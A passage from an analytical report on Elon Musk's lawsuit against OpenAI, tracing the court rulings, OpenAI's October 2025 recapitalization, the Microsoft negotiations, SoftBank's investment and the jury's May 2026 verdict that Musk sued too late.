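| 4 March 2025 | The judge | fall 2025 |
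| 14 March 2025 | Musk and OpenAI jointly | December 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | The judge | 16 March 2026 |

Without an injunction, the lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from restructuring, and a later trial gave it time to finish first. This may explain why OpenAI agreed to wait, despite what it could lose by missing SoftBank's deadline. On the day the judge set the trial date, Nayak and Metz noted in *Musk-Altman fight over OpenAI overhaul set for March trial* that OpenAI might finish restructuring before the trial.

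Musk had more to lose from the delay. If OpenAI restructured before the trial, he would have to ask the court to undo a completed deal, which the blogger thought would be "really hard" in practice. But the final move to March may not have hurt him much. A jury trial that began in December could easily have run past the end of the year, and the judge would then have needed time to decide what to order. Musk probably lost his best chance of a ruling before the deadline when he agreed to propose December instead of fall.

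The new date greatly reduced the risk that a verdict would cost OpenAI SoftBank's money, but some risk remained. Musk could have asked for another injunction if he found better evidence, and the attorneys general did not have to wait for the trial. SoftBank had also allowed for an extension into early 2026 "in certain circumstances". If OpenAI had needed it, the trial could have begun before the restructuring was finished.

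### Which claims survived

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, issued on 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) ruled on the claims she had picked for the first trial. She had adopted OpenAI's list of claims for that trial over Musk's. She did not decide whether Musk's allegations were true.

| Claim | Against OpenAI's side | Against Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | survived | not made |
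| Breach of an implied contract | survived | not made |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | survived | not made |
| Unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit) | survived | survived |
| Interference with a contract | dismissed | survived |
| Aiding a breach of fiduciary duty | dismissed | survived |
| Aiding fraud | dismissed | dismissed |
| Breach of an express contract | dismissed | not made |
| False advertising under California law | dismissed | not made |
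| Racketeering | dismissed, with leave to amend | dismissed, with leave to amend |

The judge did not accept that emails from 2015 to 2019 formed an express contract, but she allowed Musk to argue that the parties' conduct implied one. The false advertising claim failed partly because Musk had helped write some of the public statements he said had misled him.

Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025) emphasized how much Musk had lost. For the SoftBank funding, the trust claim's survival mattered most, because his request to block the restructuring was based on that claim. The judge dealt with the claim in one sentence, referring back to her March order.

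OpenAI also argued that Musk had waited too long to sue for fraud. The law gave him three years, and Altman had emailed him about the first for-profit entity in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the email did not concern the nonprofit, which was the subject of the alleged promises, and that she could not decide the point on the evidence so far. A year later, the jury rejected Musk's case because he had sued too late.

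## How the restructuring was completed and the money paid

On 5 May 2025, four days after the judge let Musk's trust claim go ahead, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, about nine weeks before the end of the year, and SoftBank paid in full in December. Musk was still trying to undo the restructuring when he lost at trial in May 2026.

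### The change of plan in May

The December 2024 plan would have let the new public benefit corporation run itself. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would control the corporation and own a large stake, whose size independent financial advisers would help set. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that control was the one key difference between the plans. Altman told employees that OpenAI was still "moving to a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

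That was the only part of the plan that SoftBank's published condition required. Altman told reporters that SoftBank was prepared to invest its full $30 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. He had an obvious reason to say so, but SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, backed him up on 13 May. Goto said that "nothing has really changed" and that the new direction was "something that we expected", NBC DFW reported. He added that OpenAI still had to finish the restructuring by the end of the year.

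Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the new plan a "transparent dodge", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control* (2025). He objected that charitable assets would still benefit private people and companies, including Altman and Microsoft. OpenAI replied that Musk's decision to keep suing proved he had only ever wanted to slow it down.

Musk had asked the court to stop transfers of the nonprofit's assets, and the nonprofit was still going to exchange its claims on profits for a number of shares that nobody had settled yet.

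### Whether Musk caused the change

OpenAI said it changed the plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Unsurprisingly, it did not mention Musk.

Some journalists gave Musk a little credit. Konnath (2025), in *OpenAI Abandons For-Profit Plan After Musk Suit Is Preserved*, noted that the announcement came days after the judge refused to throw out most of his case. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s nonprofit play just changed the AI power balance* suggested that pressure from critics like Musk could have played a part, but also noted that former employees, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups had urged the attorneys general to block the plan. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI to remain under nonprofit control* wrote that Musk "just scored some points", which is more a comment on the feud than a claim about what caused the change.

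The timing is only weak evidence that the May ruling led OpenAI to change its plan, because OpenAI is unlikely to have redesigned the plan and discussed it with two attorneys general in the four days after the ruling. The judge's March order, which showed OpenAI that she took the trust claim seriously, is a more plausible influence.

The attorneys general probably mattered much more than Musk did. They did not need his emails to challenge the restructuring, and Delaware had opened its review before he asked for an injunction or made his bid. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 and kept dealing with OpenAI directly. Musk probably added some pressure, but the two offices had their own reasons to raise the question of control.

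If Musk did help bring about the change, he may have made the SoftBank money safer. OpenAI gave up something that SoftBank's published terms did not require, which removed one of the regulators' most likely reasons to sue.

### Microsoft and the deadline

Goto warned in May that "some people may intervene in this project" and that it might not go smoothly. He named no one, but he could have meant Musk. Most of the reporting that followed was about Microsoft.

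According to The Edge Singapore, only OpenAI insiders, Microsoft and other early investors had a direct say in approving the restructuring, and Microsoft was the only investor still negotiating with OpenAI. The two companies disagreed about how much of the new company Microsoft should own and about Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future technology, including technology from Windsurf, an AI coding company OpenAI had agreed to buy for $3 billion.

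By June the talks were going badly. *A $20 billion clock is ticking for OpenAI* (2025) described Microsoft as reportedly the "biggest impediment" to the restructuring. It cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had considered involving antitrust regulators, and a *Financial Times* report that Microsoft was willing to walk away. The article also listed Musk's lawsuit as one of two major roadblocks to OpenAI's original plan. The other was the legal requirement that the nonprofit get fair market value for its assets, where his bid could have mattered.

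Microsoft could wait. Its existing contract ran until 2030, and the company seemed satisfied with the terms, according to Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement*. OpenAI had to finish restructuring by SoftBank's December deadline or risk losing part of its funding. That deadline strengthened Microsoft's position regardless of what Musk did.

The *Financial Times* reported on 27 August that the Microsoft talks could delay the restructuring into 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restructuring Delayed by Negotiations With Microsoft*. TipRanks, summarizing the same report, said SoftBank could then withhold $10 billion, the lower of the two press estimates.

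People close to OpenAI had told the *Financial Times* that they expected investors to honor their commitments even if the restructuring was late, according to Pakistan Today. They had an interest in sounding confident, but SoftBank's terms allowed an extension into early 2026 in some circumstances. SoftBank had also already invested billions in OpenAI, so it had little reason to leave the company short of money over a few weeks' delay.

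OpenAI and Microsoft came close to a deal on 11 September. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) reported that OpenAI said the same day that the nonprofit would get at least $100 billion in shares. That was slightly more than Musk had offered. OpenAI may have had his offer in mind, since a lower figure would have been awkward to defend, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

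The final agreement gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. OpenAI could no longer decide alone when it had reached artificial general intelligence, a decision that could have ended or changed some of Microsoft's rights. An independent panel would have to verify any such announcement. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider.

In *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, Nolan (2025) called these negotiations OpenAI's "main obstacle" to completing the restructuring, which seems right. Musk's bid may have made it a little harder to divide the shares by drawing attention to the nonprofit's portion, but most of what the two companies argued about had nothing to do with him.

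### The recapitalization of 28 October

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The capped-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The nonprofit received 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft 27 percent. The remaining 47 percent went to other shareholders, including SoftBank, other investors and employees.

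Delaware's attorney general issued a "Statement of No Objection". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. He said he had secured concessions requiring OpenAI to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety, and stay in California. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the company had made "several changes" after nearly a year of talks with the two offices, according to Fortune (2025). None of Bonta's concessions reduced what SoftBank was to receive.

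The companies valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. At that valuation, the nonprofit's 26 percent was worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk's $97.4 billion bid.

But OpenAI had become much more valuable since the bid. At the valuation under discussion in February 2025, a 26 percent stake would have been worth a fifth less than Musk offered. By October, the nonprofit would have needed a stake worth about $162 billion to hold the same share of the company that Musk's bid represented in February.

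| Valuation of OpenAI | Value of a 26 percent stake | Musk's bid as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion (early 2025) | $78 billion | 32.5% |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $130 billion | 19.5% |

It is doubtful that Musk raised the price of the restructuring by much, because the press was already reporting a stake of at least 25 percent for the nonprofit four months before his bid. If OpenAI later hoped to give the nonprofit much less, the bid may have helped prevent that, though the regulators could also have prevented it on their own.

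The nonprofit also kept the control that Musk's group would have taken, and its shares have since risen in value. At the 2026 trial, defense lawyers valued its stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

### SoftBank's payment and what Musk could still undo

SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its $30 billion commitment on 26 December 2025, SoftBank Group announced. It had paid the other $7.5 billion in April. Co-investors had added $11 billion, so OpenAI received $41 billion, a billion more than planned. SoftBank now owned about 11 percent of OpenAI. It made the final payment while Musk's lawsuit was still pending, with a trial a few months away.

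OpenAI could no longer lose the money by missing a deadline, but Musk could still ask the court to reverse the deal that SoftBank had paid for. The day after the recapitalization, Musk's lawyer Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

If Musk had won at trial, the court could have undone the restructuring and ended OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, according to Built In's *Why Elon Musk Lost His Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. He also wanted Altman off the board, and damages that The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to the nonprofit. Fortune reported that OpenAI called his last-minute proposal of remedies a "legal ambush".

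If the court had undone the restructuring, it would have had to decide what SoftBank owned, since SoftBank's shares existed only because of the recapitalization. The judge might have put investors back under profit caps, or let them keep their shares and given the nonprofit a larger stake. It is unclear whether SoftBank could have demanded its money back. OpenAI would have found it very hard to refund the money, because it was raising it to spend on computing.

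Damages could have been just as serious. If the court had ordered OpenAI to pay the full $134 billion to the nonprofit, the payment would have been more than three times what OpenAI raised in the whole SoftBank round and nearly seven times the $20 billion that had depended on the restructuring. If OpenAI's value had fallen by the same amount, SoftBank's 11 percent stake would have lost about $15 billion, half of what SoftBank had invested under the March 2025 agreement. This is close to a worst case, because Microsoft was also a defendant and the judge could have awarded far less.

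By early 2026 the possible loss was larger than a year earlier but much less likely. Musk now had to win at trial, persuade the judge to order a drastic remedy, and defend that remedy on appeal. He also had to justify reversing a restructuring that two attorneys general had reviewed and accepted.

### Another $30 billion before the trial

On 27 February 2026, six weeks after the judge sent the trust claim to trial, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion.

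SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes a deal that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, almost 50 percent more than in October. SoftBank planned to pay $30 billion in three equal instalments, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. This would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent. The investment was subject to "customary closing conditions", and the announcement did not mention Musk's lawsuit.

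SoftBank knew by then that a jury would hear the case and that Musk wanted to undo the restructuring. Its willingness to invest at a much higher valuation is good evidence that the lawsuit had not deterred OpenAI's most important funder. SoftBank probably thought that Musk would lose or that the court would not grant everything he wanted.

It's weaker evidence that the risk was small. SoftBank had already invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI and stood to lose heavily if the company ran short of money, so it had reasons to continue that a new investor would not have had. The full contract could also have included protections that the announcement didn't mention. Customary closing conditions often require that no court has forbidden the deal, and SoftBank planned to pay two of the three installments after the trial was due to begin. We also can't infer much about the lawsuit from the price, since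 SoftBank might have paid even more without it.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk had cut his case to two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury's verdict on them was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision.

Musk's lawyers tried to show that he had given money for a specific purpose. Law360 describes messages from 2015 in which Altman asked him to donate $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they had to discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. This exchange seems to be somewhat stronger evidence than the emails the judge had called "highly suggestive" in 2025, because Musk raised the condition when Altman asked for the money.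 The defense answered that the donations, $38 million by the count used at trial, were not specific enough to create a trust.

The jury never had to choose between these arguments, because OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and he filed the federal lawsuit in August 2024. He testified that he had realized only in late 2022, when Microsoft was about to invest another $10 billion, that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. If the three years ran from then, he was well within the limit. The defense argued that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the cutoff. Musk had known about the for-profit subsidiary since 2019.

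On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that both claims had been filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", and that she would confirm the dismissal in a short written ruling.

Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". He is right that nobody ruled on the substance of his case. According to The Decoder, the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Nor did they consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted unfairly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

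A time limit on lawsuits is more than a technicality, because people make plans assuming that old arrangements are safe from challenge. By 2026, investors had put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI's business. If Musk knew enough to sue years earlier, it was fair to ask why he had let them invest before suing.

For SoftBank, the unanswered question about the trust matters less than it might seem, because the attorneys general, who are best placed to raise it again, had already accepted the restructuring. The main remaining risk is that an appeals court revives Musk's claims.

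Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts can correct a judge's reading of the law but rarely overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk learned of the alleged breach is largely factual. His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Its progress since then is unclear.

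Musk also has some antitrust claims left from the part of the case that the judge postponed in 2025. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that in July 2026 he won an order that could lead the court to consider them, but doubted that the claims would get far, given the judge's skepticism. These claims concern competition and OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, so they seem much less likely than the trust claim to put SoftBank's shares at risk.
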